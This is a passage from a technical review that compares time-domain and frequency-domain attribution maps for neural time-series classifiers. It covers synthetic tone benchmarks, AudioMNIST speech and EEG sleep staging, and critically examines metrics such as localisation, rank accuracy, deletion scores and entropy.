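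Plain gradients, without multiplication by the input, scored only 0.51 and 0.46. Vielhaben and colleagues explain that a gradient measures local effects instead of a feature's overall contribution. The answer key may also have lowered the scores. They describe the correct answer as the planted frequencies that belong to the recording's label, so only the frequencies present count. But a network should also be sensitive to the absent ones, because adding one would change the class. A gradient map that marked all four frequencies equally would average 0.5 against that key if all 16 classes were equally common, which is close to the reported scores.

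### What short windows lose

The same method works for the short-time DFT. Rebuilding a recording from overlapping windows means adding up the inverse transforms and dividing each sample by the total window weight at that time step. The relevance formula includes the same division. Total relevance is still conserved for any choice of window, but relevance within each stretch of time is conserved only if the windows are rectangular and do not overlap.

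Short windows made the maps much less precise:

| Window length | Spacing of entries, in cycles per recording | Localisation, low noise | Localisation, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,560 steps (plain DFT) | 1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 1,280 steps | 2 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 640 steps | 4 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 256 steps | 10 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

With 256-step windows, the entries stand for frequencies 0, 10, 20 and so on, up to half the sampling rate. None of the planted frequencies falls on an entry, and frequency 5 is halfway between two. The energy of frequency 16 spreads over the same entries as that of irrelevant neighbours such as 15 and 17, so even a perfect explainer couldn't separate them in this representation.

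A short window normally gives better timing in return, but that doesn't help here because these tones last for the whole recording. A time-frequency map would be more likely to score well if the tones came and went, so the low score of 0.36 is weak evidence about how useful such maps are in general.

### FreqRISE: averaging over random masks

LRP and integrated gradients need access to the inside of a network. FreqRISE needs only its outputs. It adapts RISE, an explainer for images that hides random parts of a picture and records how the prediction changes. For one recording and one class, it works as follows:

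1. Take the DFT of the recording. Because of the symmetry of the spectrum, 2,560 steps give 1,281 distinct entries.
2. Draw a random mask that keeps each entry with probability 0.5 and sets the rest to zero.
3. Apply the inverse DFT to the masked spectrum, which gives an altered recording.
4. Run the network on the altered recording and note the probability of the class.
5. Repeat with 3,000 masks, then average the masks, weighting each by the probability it produced.

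In symbols, with $S$ masks $M_1,\dots,M_S$ and class probabilities $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_S$, the score of frequency $k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{0.5\,S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\hat y_i\, M_i[k].$$

The sum includes only the masks that keep frequency $k$, about $0.5\,S$ of them. The score therefore estimates the average probability of the class when $k$ is present and the other frequencies are kept or removed at random.

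Suppose a recording contains all four planted frequencies, and a perfect network gives their class a probability of 1 if all four survive the mask and 0 otherwise. When frequency 16 survives, the other three also survive with probability $1/8$, so its score is 0.125. An irrelevant frequency has no effect on the outcome, so its score is the probability that all four planted frequencies survive, which is $1/16$, or 0.0625.

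The number of masks matters because the irrelevant scores vary by chance. Out of 3,000 masks, about 188 keep all four planted frequencies. Each planted frequency is in all 188, while an irrelevant one is typically in about 94, give or take 7, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. With only 100 masks, about six would keep all four. Around 20 irrelevant frequencies would also be in all six by chance and would tie with the planted ones.

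Brüsch and colleagues score the maps by rank accuracy. If the recording contains $K$ planted frequencies, they take the $K$ highest-scoring entries and count what fraction are correct. They also report complexity, the Shannon entropy of the map:

| Explainer | Rank accuracy, low noise | Rank accuracy, noisy | Complexity, low noise | Complexity, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 99.1% | 52.4% | 1.10 | 1.96 |
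| LRP | 99.1% | 63.8% | 1.11 | 1.34 |
| FreqRISE | 100% | 100% | 7.09 | 7.09 |
| FreqRISE with a threshold | 100% | 100% | 1.17 | 1.17 |

FreqRISE found every planted frequency with both networks. The price is 3,000 runs of the network for each map, and speech recordings took 10,000.

### High complexity and a convenient threshold

A complexity of 7.09 is close to the maximum of $\ln 1281 \approx 7.16$ for 1,281 entries. By this measure, the FreqRISE maps are almost as uninformative as a flat line, even though they rank the frequencies perfectly.

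For the perfect network, FreqRISE scores the planted frequencies only twice as high as the irrelevant ones, whether the recording contains one planted frequency or all four. The 1,277 irrelevant entries together receive more than 99% of the total score. FreqRISE can't give them a score of zero because the network still predicts the class under some of the masks that keep them. Integrated gradients and LRP, by contrast, give a score of zero to any entry whose coefficient is zero.

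Brüsch and colleagues therefore set every score below the 0.997 quantile to zero. This lowers the complexity to 1.17, about what three equally large scores would give. The rank accuracy stays the same because the threshold doesn't change the order of the top scores.

Keeping the top 0.3% of 1,281 entries leaves about four, which is suspiciously close to the number of planted frequencies, also four. If a recording contains only one of them, the map still keeps about three irrelevant entries, which for a perfect network would be about half as high as the correct one. Rank accuracy doesn't penalise this, because it takes the number of entries to check from the answer key. Someone explaining a real network wouldn't know that number, and Brüsch and colleagues acknowledge that they need a more rigorous way to choose the threshold.

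### Why the two sets of scores differ

In the noisy test, Vielhaben and colleagues report 0.80 for both integrated gradients and LRP, while Brüsch and colleagues report 52.4% and 63.8% respectively. The two papers use different measures, so these numbers do not show a disagreement. Localisation is a form of relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total score that falls in the right place. Rank accuracy measures only whether the highest scores fall there. Baer (2026) lists mass and rank accuracy as separate standard measures in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for this kind of test.

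For the perfect network and a recording with all four planted frequencies, the FreqRISE map without a threshold has a rank accuracy of 100%, but only 0.6% of its total score falls on the planted frequencies. The noisy maps of Vielhaben and colleagues lose localisation because a small amount of relevance is spread over the noise, which would hardly affect their ranking.

So the choice of measure can't explain why integrated gradients and LRP did so badly on rank accuracy. The networks are a more likely reason. Brüsch and colleagues trained their own networks, with more layers and a tenth as much data, and on these the two methods no longer agreed with each other.

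Brüsch and colleagues conclude that the two gradient-based explainers are susceptible to noise in the data. But they describe their test recordings as noise-free, so the noise was apparently present only during training. If they computed the maps on those recordings, every coefficient from 60 upwards was practically zero, and integrated gradients could assign it almost no relevance. The misplaced scores must then have gone to irrelevant sinusoids between 1 and 59, which would be a different failure from the one Vielhaben and colleagues traced to frequencies above 60.

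At least two explanations are possible. The network trained on noisy data may respond to some irrelevant sinusoids, in which case integrated gradients could be partly right about it. Or integrated gradients may go wrong because it follows a path through ever fainter copies of the recording, which are unlike anything in the training data. FreqRISE has an advantage here because many of its altered recordings look like ordinary training examples. Removing half the components from a recording with 10 to 50 sinusoids leaves roughly 5 to 25, all at full strength. Altered recordings of speech or brain activity are less likely to look natural.

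### How far to trust the answer key

The benchmark shows that both methods can recover frequency evidence from a network that works on time steps. It can't show that frequency is generally the better domain, because the class depends on frequency by design. Baer's package instead places the evidence in a short window of time, which favours time maps just as strongly.

The answer key also assumes that the network uses all four planted frequencies and no others. Vielhaben and colleagues reason that because the task is simple and the accuracy is close to 100%, a correct map should give positive relevance only to the planted frequencies. The network could hardly identify all 16 subsets without using all four, but high accuracy doesn't rule out that it also responds to other frequencies.

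Suppose that the planted frequencies add 10 points to the score of the correct class, while 26 irrelevant sinusoids each add or subtract 0.2, half of them in each direction. The irrelevant effects cancel out and would rarely change a prediction, so the accuracy could still be close to 100%. But a map that reported all these effects correctly would have a localisation of only $10/12.6\approx0.79$, and someone who used the planted frequencies as the answer key would blame the explainer for the shortfall.

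Kechris and colleagues call separating a map's errors from the model's a major challenge in evaluating attribution maps. Holzapfel and colleagues also state that there is no direct ground truth for what a network relies on, and that synthetic benchmarks are informative only when the data make the network's behaviour highly predictable. They therefore kept their frequency data to a single channel, because they expected a network with several channels to learn local shapes in the waveform instead of the planted bands. Even with one channel, one of the patterns they extracted combined a planted band with content near zero frequency. They take this to reflect how the network combines information, but knowing which bands were planted isn't enough to rule out an error in the map.

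FreqRISE gives some independent support for the key. It removes frequencies and measures the effect, and the planted ones ranked highest every time. This is good evidence that they matter most to those networks, though a ranking can't show that the others don't matter at all. A more direct check would be to remove every irrelevant sinusoid and see whether the class scores change, then remove one planted frequency and see whether the prediction switches to the matching class. Neither paper reports this check for the synthetic data.

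The answer key omits absent frequencies, although they are also evidence. A recording that contains only frequencies 5 and 16 belongs to its class partly because 32 and 53 are missing. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives a missing frequency a score of zero, and FreqRISE leaves it at the background level, because masking something that isn't there changes nothing. For the class with none of the four frequencies, all the evidence is absence. Holzapfel and colleagues include absence in their answer key because a network can learn it as easily as presence. For integrated gradients, one remedy would be a baseline that contains all four tones, so that a missing tone differs from the baseline.

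The planted tones are unusually easy to remove because each completes a whole number of cycles, so there is no spectral leakage. A tone with 16.5 cycles would put only about 40% of its energy on each of the two nearest entries of the spectrum, and deleting one of them would leave more than half of the energy in place. FLEXtime (Brüsch et al.) criticises FreqRISE for zeroing individual components, which can cause artefacts in the signal, and for the computation needed to sample so many masks. It replaces single frequencies with bands, which better match the rhythms in real recordings.

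## Recordings of spoken digits

The frequencies of a voice differ between speakers and change within a word, so they are harder to identify than planted tones. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals* (Becker, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) introduced AudioMNIST, which contains 30,000 recordings of 60 people each saying every digit from zero to nine 50 times in English. A network can learn to identify either the digit or the speaker's sex, and the two tasks need different evidence.

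The main cue to a speaker's sex is the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. Vielhaben and colleagues cite typical ranges of 85–155 Hz for men and 165–255 Hz for women. A voice also has energy at the harmonics, which are whole multiples of the fundamental. The cue is close to a frequency signature because it is present whenever the vocal folds vibrate.

The digit depends on the resonances of the mouth and throat, called formants, and on the order in which they occur. A plain spectrum shows this order badly. Playing a recording backwards leaves the magnitude of every DFT entry unchanged, so magnitudes alone can't distinguish a word from its reversal. In the first version of the FreqRISE paper, *Explaining time series models using frequency masking* (2024), Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues therefore expected the evidence for the speaker's sex to be localised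 in frequency and the evidence for the digit to be localised in both time and frequency.

Becker and colleagues reduced the recordings to 8,000 samples per second and placed each one at a random position in a one-second window of zeros. Each spectrum therefore has 4,001 distinct entries, one per hertz. For the sex task they used the 12 women and 12 of the 48 men, and tested each network on six speakers who were not in its training data. Their waveform network averaged 92.5% accuracy on digits and 91.7% on sex. Accuracy on sex varied a lot between test groups because the network misclassified most recordings of one speaker, who made up a sixth of a group.

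### A voice over time and over frequency

Vielhaben and colleagues trained the same kind of waveform network to classify speaker sex and explained its predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For one female speaker, the relevance over time was spread fairly evenly across the loud part of the recording, and they could not tell from it what strategy the network used. The relevance over frequency peaked at a fundamental between 180 and 200 Hz and at its harmonics.

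Brüsch and colleagues describe an LRP time map for another female speaker as very sparse but scattered. The two descriptions are probably compatible, because a small share of the samples can hold most of the relevance and still be spread across the whole word. The map then looks uniform when the whole word is in view. Becker and colleagues zoomed in on a twentieth of a second and found that mainly the samples of large magnitude were relevant.

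Vielhaben and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design on the magnitudes of the spectrum. It reached 98% accuracy, against 92% for the waveform network. They averaged the frequency maps of both over 3,000 test recordings and listed the bands where the average relevance was above its 90th percentile:

| Speakers | Waveform network | Spectrum network |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz | 83–160 Hz, plus 24 scattered frequencies between 293 and 436 Hz |
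| Female | 182–255 and 392–487 Hz | 157–253 and 18–20 Hz |

The lowest band for the waveform network fits the known range of the fundamental for each sex, and the higher bands are harmonics. Men with fundamentals of 99–156 Hz have second harmonics at 198–312 Hz, but the map marks only 276–307 Hz. Below 255 Hz, a man's second harmonic falls where a woman's fundamental would be, so energy there is poor evidence for either class. A network that had learned this would produce such a gap between the bands, but an average map isn't enough to confirm that this one did.

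Some of the agreement with phonetics would appear with almost any network. LRP scores depend on how much each frequency contributes to the signal, and a voice has most of its low-frequency energy at the fundamental and harmonics, so the map would have peaks there. But the two networks' relevances over frequency correlated at only 0.43 on average for the same recordings, so the maps can't both be copies of the spectrum.

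Vielhaben and colleagues interpret the correlation of 0.43 as a sign that the networks learned different strategies, with the waveform network using harmonics and the spectrum network relying mostly on the fundamental. The band at 18–20 Hz, which they attribute to noise, is also a reason not to assume that the more accurate network has the more sensible strategy. But it's hard to judge how low 0.43 is without the correlation between two waveform networks trained from different random starting weights. The averages may also rest on few voices. The test set has 3,000 recordings, half of them of female speakers, which matches one of the original test groups and would mean three women and three men.

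The explanation also depends on the choice of explainer. For the same network and the same recording of a male speaker, Brüsch and colleagues found that FreqRISE put most relevance on the fundamental, while LRP put most on the second harmonic.

The best evidence that a network uses these frequencies comes from changing them. Becker and colleagues did this with a separate network that took spectrograms as input, and whose relevance for the sex task also lay mostly at low frequencies. They rescaled the frequency axis by 1.5 or 0.66 so that each voice roughly matched the other sex. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, below the 50% expected by chance, so the network classified the voice as the opposite sex about four times out of five. Rescaling also moves the formants, so the fundamental may not be the only cue. Becker and colleagues did not run this test on the waveform network.

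What they did with the waveform network was set samples to zero. With samples chosen at random, accuracy on speaker sex began to fall only when 60% of the signal was gone. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network may rely on the overall shape of the signal's envelope, which survives random deletion. A frequency cue would survive it as well. Take a hum of amplitude 1 that lasts half a second, or 4,000 samples. Its DFT entry has a magnitude of 2,000. Deleting 60% of the samples at random leaves about 800 of that and adds noise with a typical magnitude of

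$$\sqrt{4000\times 0.6\times 0.4\times \tfrac12}\approx 22$$

per entry. The peak still stands about 36 times higher than the noise. Random deletion therefore can't separate the two explanations, but it does show how replaceable the individual time steps are, which is why a map that ranks them is of so little use here.

### Pink noise on the zeros

A frequency map is more valuable when it reveals that a network relies on a spurious cue. Vielhaben and colleagues created such a cue by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to the spoken zeros and to no other digit. A network trained on these recordings can recognise a zero by its noise. Its accuracy was about 94%, the same as that of a network trained on clean recordings, so accuracy could not show whether it used the noise.

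They first confirmed that the network had learned to rely on the noise. When they added noise to recordings of any digit, the network classified 98% of them as zero. This check gives the experiment an independent measurement of what the network does, which the maps of speaker sex lack.

They then compared LRP maps of a spoken zero for the two networks. In the time domain, both networks' relevance was spread fairly evenly over the spoken part. The only visible difference was that the network with the spurious cue also had relevance at the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody is speaking. In the frequency domain, the regular network's relevance lay on the fundamental and its harmonics, while the other network's was concentrated between 0 and 50 Hz.

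The time map in Vielhaben and colleagues' paper showed relevance in silence, which was reason enough to stop trusting the network. This contradicts their conclusion that one can detect a strategy like this only after moving to the frequency domain. The time map did not, however, identify the cue. Silent stretches might matter because of background noise, because of a click at the start of each file, or because the network was measuring the length of the word. The band below 50 Hz narrows this down a great deal, since it lies under the range of the human voice.

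The two maps also suggest different repairs. Someone who had only the time map might trim the silence, which would leave the noise underneath the speech. The frequency map suggests filtering out everything below 50 Hz and checking whether the network still classifies noisy recordings as zero. That would be a good first test, but it might not fully solve the problem. Pink noise has equal power in every octave, so only about 47% of its power between 1 and 4,000 Hz lies below 50 Hz, and a retrained network might learn to use the rest.

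The clue in the time map also depended on luck. In a clean recording the padding is exactly zero, and LRP gives no relevance to a sample of zero, whatever the network does. The noise filled the padding, so relevance could appear there. If the noise had been present only during speech, the time map would probably have shown nothing odd. For the same reason, the comparison needs one more control. The figure seems to pair the regular network with the clean copy of the recording and the other network with the noisy copy, so part of the difference between the maps, in either domain, may come from the recordings. Running the regular network on the noisy copy would show whether it does.

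### The scores disagree

The evidence so far comes from visual inspection of maps. Numerical scores support the frequency domain much less strongly, and they are inconsistent with one another.

Vielhaben and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on maps for the digit task in three domains. Each score is the area under the curve of the true class's probability against the fraction of entries added or removed. The horizontal axis has a square-root scale, so the first tenth of the entries takes up about a third of the width.

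| Explainer | Domain | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | Time | 0.73 | 0.28 | 6.69 |
| LRP | Frequency | 0.66 | 0.28 | 6.00 |
| LRP | Time-frequency | 0.69 | 0.31 | 7.26 |
| Integrated gradients | Time | 0.34 | 0.35 | 7.14 |
| Integrated gradients | Frequency | 0.60 | 0.32 | 6.97 |
| Integrated gradients | Time-frequency | 0.67 | 0.31 | 8.52 |
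| Plain gradients | Time | 0.51 | 0.41 | 6.13 |
| Plain gradients | Frequency | 0.36 | 0.59 | 7.66 |
| Plain gradients | Time-frequency | 0.36 | 0.59 | 9.96 |

The ranking of domains in this table depends on the explainer. With LRP, the best explainer overall, the frequency map is simpler, but the time map does better on insertion and the two tie on deletion. The frequency map does better than the time map on all three measures with integrated gradients, and worse on all three with plain gradients.

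Brüsch and colleagues got a different mixture. They delete between 5% and 95% of the entries and report the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better:

| Explainer | Digit: time | Digit: frequency | Digit: time-frequency | Sex: time | Sex: frequency | Sex: time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | .183 | .251 | .194 | .470 | .428 | .389 |
| LRP | .168 | .204 | .209 | .401 | .431 | .420 |
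| FreqRISE | .212 | .147 | .125 | .399 | .414 | .525 |

(In the time column, FreqRISE is simply RISE, the image explainer it adapts.)

On digits, both gradient-based explainers do best over time steps. FreqRISE does worst there, and its score of .125 in the time-frequency domain is the lowest of all. On speaker sex, the frequency domain should be clearly the best, but no explainer does best there. LRP and FreqRISE score best over time steps, and integrated gradients scores best in the time-frequency domain.

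The sex scores may not mean much, though. A network guessing between two classes gives the true one a probability of .5, and if the probability stays there from 5% to 95% deletion, the area under the curve is about .45. Nearly all the sex scores are within .06 of that. With FreqRISE's frequency map, the probability had already fallen to .434 after the first 5%, so the rest of the curve measures the network's response to recordings that no longer contain the evidence. For digits, guessing gives an area of about .09, which leaves more room for real differences.

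FreqRISE's .525 on sex is the only score that stands out. Brüsch and colleagues explain that the frequency domain is sufficient for this task, so adding time only adds complexity. Mask size is a simpler explanation. In the time-frequency domain, they drew masks on a 25 by 25 grid, with cells 160 Hz tall, and smoothed them. Over frequency alone, they used 200 cells of 20 Hz each. The fundamentals of both sexes fit into about two of the 160 Hz cells, so a grid that coarse could hardly have separated a man's fundamental from a woman's in any domain.

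In 2026, Kechris and colleagues ran cross-domain integrated gradients on the same data and added two domains. The Haar wavelet transform describes a signal by the differences between neighbouring stretches, which range in length from a single sample to half the recording. The cepstrum is the inverse transform of the logarithm of the spectrum. It turns a regular spacing between harmonics into a single peak, so a voice with harmonics every 100 Hz has a peak at 10 milliseconds.

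| Domain | Faithfulness, digit | Faithfulness, sex | Complexity, digit | Complexity, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | .190 | .446 | 6.31 | 4.61 |
| Time-frequency | .099 | .429 | 5.14 | 3.78 |
| Wavelet | .254 | .603 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| Cepstrum | .097 | .505 | 4.22 | 4.06 |

Lower scores are better. Kechris and colleagues stress that the best domain depends on the task, with the cepstrum ahead on digits and time-frequency ahead on sex. The gap on digits, .097 against .099, is too small to show that the cepstrum is better there, particularly as both scores are close to the guessing level. It's also odd that the cepstrum does so poorly on speaker sex, since it gathers the fundamental and all its harmonics into one place. For older explainers they list figures from the FreqRISE paper, and FreqRISE's time-frequency score on sex is .423 there instead of .525. If one explainer's score on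 the same task can differ by about 0.1 between reports, small differences between domains deserve little weight.

### A tenth of the steps, a tenth of the frequencies

These scores are not directly comparable across columns, because deleting the same share of entries is a different treatment in each domain. A tenth of the time steps is 800 samples, or 100 milliseconds in total. A tenth of the frequencies is 400 entries, enough to remove everything below 400 Hz. The first deletion step, 5%, removes 200 frequencies, while the range from the lowest male fundamental to the highest female one, 85 to 255 Hz, contains 171. If an explainer ranks those 171 frequencies highest, the first step removes them all, regardless of their order.

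Deleting 60% of the time steps at random barely affects a steady hum, but deleting 60% of the frequencies at random has a 60% chance of removing the hum's frequency.

Deleting samples also damages a recording differently from deleting frequencies. Zeroing a loud sample adds a click, while removing frequencies leaves artefacts spread over the whole recording. Becker and colleagues' waveform results suggest that the clicks matter. In digit classification, zeroing 1% of the samples at random lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 92%. Zeroing the loudest 1% lowered it to 85%, and zeroing the 1% with the highest LRP scores lowered it to 77%. Choosing samples by loudness, without an explainer, therefore produces about half of the drop seen with LRP. The loud samples may carry evidence, or zeroing them may just distort the waveform most.

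Vielhaben and colleagues raise this objection to their own table. They write that they can't accurately compare domains by deletion, because the altered recordings are unlike the training data in ways that may differ between domains. They respond by looking at the start of the curves, where the artefacts should be smallest, and see steep changes in the frequency and time-frequency domains. This is reasonable, but deleting only 1% of the samples lowered accuracy by 15 points, so artefacts may not be small even at the start of the curve.

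Kechris and colleagues reply instead that such benchmarks measure faithfulness under a fixed protocol, not how useful a domain is to the person reading the map. They list the evaluation of domains as an open problem. This is a fair caveat, but their claim that the best domain depends on the task rests partly on the same benchmark results.

Comparisons within one column, such as FreqRISE against LRP over frequencies, are more reliable because both explainers are tested with the same deletions. For comparisons across columns, it would help to compare each map with a random map in its own domain. Brüsch and colleagues include random deletion and deletion by amplitude in their frequency and time-frequency plots. The cross-domain table from 2026 has no such baseline, so we can't tell whether the cepstral maps are good or whether deleting any 5% of the cepstrum ruins a recording.

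### Choosing a domain by its sparsity

The other way to choose a domain is to take the one with the simplest relevance maps. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that in the domain most informative to the model, a few features are enough for the prediction, so relevance concentrates on them and entropy is low. For LRP, entropy is 6.00 in the frequency domain and 6.69 in the time domain, so this criterion favors frequency.

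The frequency map's lower entropy could come entirely from its shorter list of scores. For LRP, its entropy of 6.00 is what 403 equal scores would give, which is 10% of the 4,001 frequencies. The time map's 6.69 is what 804 equal scores would give, which is 10% of the 8,000 time steps. Relative to its length, the frequency map is no more concentrated than the time map. For integrated gradients, the time map is more concentrated, with the equivalent of 16% of the time steps against 27% of the frequencies. One of the time-frequency values, 9.96, is too high for a natural logarithm over 8,000 entries, so the paper may use base 2. In that case, the time map would be slightly more concentrated for LRP too. Adjusting for length favors the time domain somewhat, because the silent padding adds to the number of time steps but always scores zero.

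Vielhaben and colleagues did not always trust the entropy either. It ranked time-frequency maps as more complex than time maps, but they saw distinct peaks in the time-frequency maps. They suspected that the sharp edges of their windows had caused fringes in the spectrum. They may well be right, but this means they were judging by eye when to trust the entropy.

Rezaei and Liu state the assumption behind all this openly. Their premise is that a sparser explanation is more interpretable to the user and more likely to reveal the nature of the series, and they propose selecting the domain automatically by a measure such as sparsity. They also noticed that entropy depends on length, and designed a replacement. If $E_i$ are the map's scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $n$ is their number, the sparsity is

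$$\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-E_i)}{n-1}\right)^{\beta},$$

with a constant $\beta>1$ that spreads the values out. A single non-zero score gives 1 and a flat map gives 0. On a dataset of household electricity use, entropy favoured the frequency map, at 3.35 against 3.50, while the new measure favoured the time map, at 0.80 against 0.40. Even someone who accepts that sparser is better still has to decide which formula defines sparse.

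On AudioMNIST, their measure was highest in the time-frequency domain for six of the eight explainers they considered faithful with a ResNet. For integrated gradients, however, the sparsest map was also the least faithful:

| Domain | Predictions changed by deleting the marked entries | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 88% | 0.87 |
| Frequency | 96% | 0.86 |
| Time-frequency | 75% | 0.93 |

The 88% is not impressive in itself. If the network is naming digits, blanking every recording would change about 90% of the predictions.

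The wavelet maps from 2026 are a more extreme case. Their complexity on digits is 1.30, lower than the entropy of four equal scores and by far the lowest in the comparison. Choosing by entropy alone would therefore favor them, although their faithfulness is the worst on both tasks.

To address this danger, Rezaei and Liu report faithfulness next to sparsity and leave out the sparsity of any map that changes fewer than half of the predictions. This guards against sparse maps that are wrong, but not against maps that are sparse and faithful yet uninformative. They allow any one-to-one transform as an explanation domain, including a rotation of the 8,000-dimensional space of recordings that points the first axis along the recording being explained. In the new coordinates, the recording has a single non-zero entry, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives that entry the entire score.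 The entropy is zero, deleting the entry erases the recording, and keeping it preserves the output exactly. The map therefore gets a perfect result on every test in this section, even though it shows only that the network responded to the recording.

Frequency maps are better than this because people knew what a hertz was before anyone looked at the network. A sparse map is a finding when it comes from a fixed, familiar transform, as with the 0–50 Hz band in the noisy zeros. But sparsity doesn't make the domain meaningful, and a digit may need many entries to describe it properly. Brüsch and colleagues say that the higher complexity of FreqRISE's time-frequency maps may be necessary for spoken digits. They also write that no existing method can estimate the "correct" domain and that the choice is up to experts in the field. Rezaei and Liu likewise leave the final choice of domain and measure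 to the practitioner.

Someone who wants to know when a sound occurred needs an attribution map over time, even if the map over frequencies has fewer peaks. In *Evaluating the Temporal Detection Capability of Integrated Gradients Applied on Sound Classifier*, Dumpis and Virtanen (2026) tested whether integrated gradients can locate household sounds in synthetic mixtures, using a classifier trained only on which sounds a clip contained, not when they occurred. The highest attribution score fell inside a true event 82.6% of the time. The marked stretches matched the events only moderately, with a mean overlap of 0.39 out of 1, but even a network trained on exact timings reached only 0.45.

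## Sleep stages from brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the voltage between electrodes on the scalp. To stage a night's sleep, a technician divides the recording into 30-second epochs and labels each one as wakefulness, one of three progressively deeper stages (N1, N2 and N3) or rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep. The scoring rules depend heavily on frequency, so frequency maps seem well suited to sleep staging. Explainers that learn a mask over frequencies still rely on the assumption that the evidence is sparse and smooth, but across frequencies instead of across time.

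### What technicians look for

Clinicians describe the EEG in bands. Batizi and Valavi (2026), in *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?*, put delta at 0.5 to 4 Hz, theta between 4 and 8, alpha between 8 and 13, and beta between 13 and 30. A fifth band, sigma, covers roughly 11 to 16 Hz and so overlaps alpha and beta. The main signs of each stage, from their summary and from Alcala‐Zermeno, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Seminar in Epileptology*, are:

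| Stage | Signs in the EEG | How long they last |
|---|---|---|
| Wake | Alpha rhythm with eyes closed, beta activity | Much of the epoch |
| N1 | Weak mixed activity, mostly 4–7 Hz; vertex sharp waves | Throughout; under 0.5 seconds each |
| N2 | Sleep spindles (11–16 Hz); K-complexes | 0.5–1 second each; a single wave |
| N3 | Slow waves (0.5–2 Hz) of at least 75 microvolts | At least 20% of the epoch |
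| REM | Weak mixed activity, sometimes sawtooth waves | Throughout |

N3 comes closest to a frequency signature, though its rule also sets a minimum amplitude and a minimum duration of six seconds. N2 is quite different because it is identified by spindles and K-complexes. A spindle is a short burst of a rhythm, so it has both a frequency and a time. A K-complex is one large wave with a negative and a positive phase, and is an event in the same sense as a heartbeat.

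Brüsch and colleagues tested their explainers on Sleep-EDF, a public collection of recordings sampled 100 times per second. They trained a convolutional network on one EEG channel, Fpz–Cz, which measures the voltage between the forehead and the top of the head. Each 30-second epoch has 3,000 samples, which give 1,501 distinct DFT entries spaced one thirtieth of a hertz apart.

### One spindle, sixty components

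Suppose a 30-second epoch contains one spindle, a 13 Hz wave of amplitude $A$ that lasts one second. The DFT describes the epoch with waves that last all 30 seconds, and the one at 13 Hz has an amplitude of $A/30$. Deleting it leaves the spindle at 97% of its amplitude and adds a faint 13 Hz wave to the other 29 seconds. Removing 90% of the spindle's energy requires deleting all the DFT entries from 12 to 14 Hz, about 60 of them.

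Most natural signals occupy bands because anything brief has a broad spectrum. Biological rhythms also drift, so one spindle may be at 12.6 Hz and the next at 13.3 Hz. A mask that scores single DFT entries has to learn roughly 60 weights to describe one spindle, and each weight has little effect on its own.

Deleting a whole range of entries causes another problem. Keeping $K$ neighbouring entries centred on entry $k_0$, along with their mirror images, amounts to replacing every sample with a copy of the pattern

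$$h[n] = \frac{2}{N}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k_0 n}{N}\right)\frac{\sin(\pi K n/N)}{\sin(\pi n/N)},$$

scaled by that sample, and adding up the copies. The pattern is tallest at $n=0$, but its ripples die away slowly and reach across the whole recording. This is ringing, and it comes from the sharp edges of the cut.

Brüsch and colleagues show the effect by keeping only 124–130 Hz of a recording of a man saying "one". With 8,000 samples and $K=7$, the main part of the pattern extends 143 milliseconds to either side, and the next ripple is more than a fifth as high as the main part. The DFT also treats the recording as a loop, so ripples that run off the end come back at the start. The filtered signal had obvious artefacts in its first 2,800 samples, while an ordinary bandpass filter for the same range produced none. *ERPLAB*, which describes software for analysing brain responses, similarly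 warns that filters that are ideal in the frequency domain can create artificial peaks and oscillations over time.

### A mask over bands

FLEXtime avoids these sharp cuts by using a filterbank, a set of bandpass filters that together cover the frequency axis. Each filter computes a weighted sum of a fixed number of neighbouring samples, so its ringing can't extend beyond that length. If $h_b$ is filter $b$ of $B$ and $m_b$ is its mask weight, the masked recording is

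$$x^M = \sum_{b=1}^{B} m_b\,(h_b * x).$$

The explained network stays fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

$$-\hat y_c \ln \hat y_c^M + \lambda\max\!\left(\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B} m_b - r,\;0\right),$$

where $\hat y_c$ is the original probability of the class and $\hat y_c^M$ is its probability after masking. The first term keeps the prediction intact. The second is the sparsity penalty, which applies only when the average weight exceeds a threshold $r$. Brüsch and colleagues set $\lambda=1$ throughout. For sleep they used 256 filters, each about 0.2 Hz wide, and $r=0.1$.

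These settings let the mask keep a tenth of the axis, about 5 of the 50 Hz, without penalty. When the network is nearly certain of the class, keeping another tenth adds a penalty of 0.1, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the masked probability by a factor of at least $e^{0.1}\approx1.11$. Keeping all the bands adds a penalty of 0.9, equivalent to the loss from an unpenalized mask that lowers the class probability to 0.41. This encourages sparsity less strongly than Dynamask's growing area penalty.

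Sparsity in frequency is still an assumption about the evidence, and wakefulness may not satisfy it. In the average spectra that Batizi and Valavi computed from the same EEG channel, waking epochs have at least 5.5 decibels more power at 15–30 Hz than any other stage, or about 3.5 times as much. That range covers 30% of the frequency axis. If a network recognises wakefulness by this broad rise, any third of the range may be enough to preserve the prediction. The mask then has the same problem as a one-second block in a ten-second tone, because its edges suggest a precise location that doesn't affect the prediction.

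The filters can also blur events in time. *Interbrain synchrony analysis for fNIRS*, a primer on signal processing for brain recordings, explains that sharper frequency cutoffs require longer responses in time. FLEXtime's sleep filters are 901 samples long, so a one-second spindle that passes through a single filter is spread over as much as ten seconds. If the mask keeps all ten or so filters between 12 and 14 Hz at equal weight, most of that spreading cancels and the spindle stays compact. An uneven mask therefore blurs events more than a smooth one does, which is a physical reason, besides tidiness, to prefer masks that are smooth over frequency.

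### Dynamask's penalties on single components

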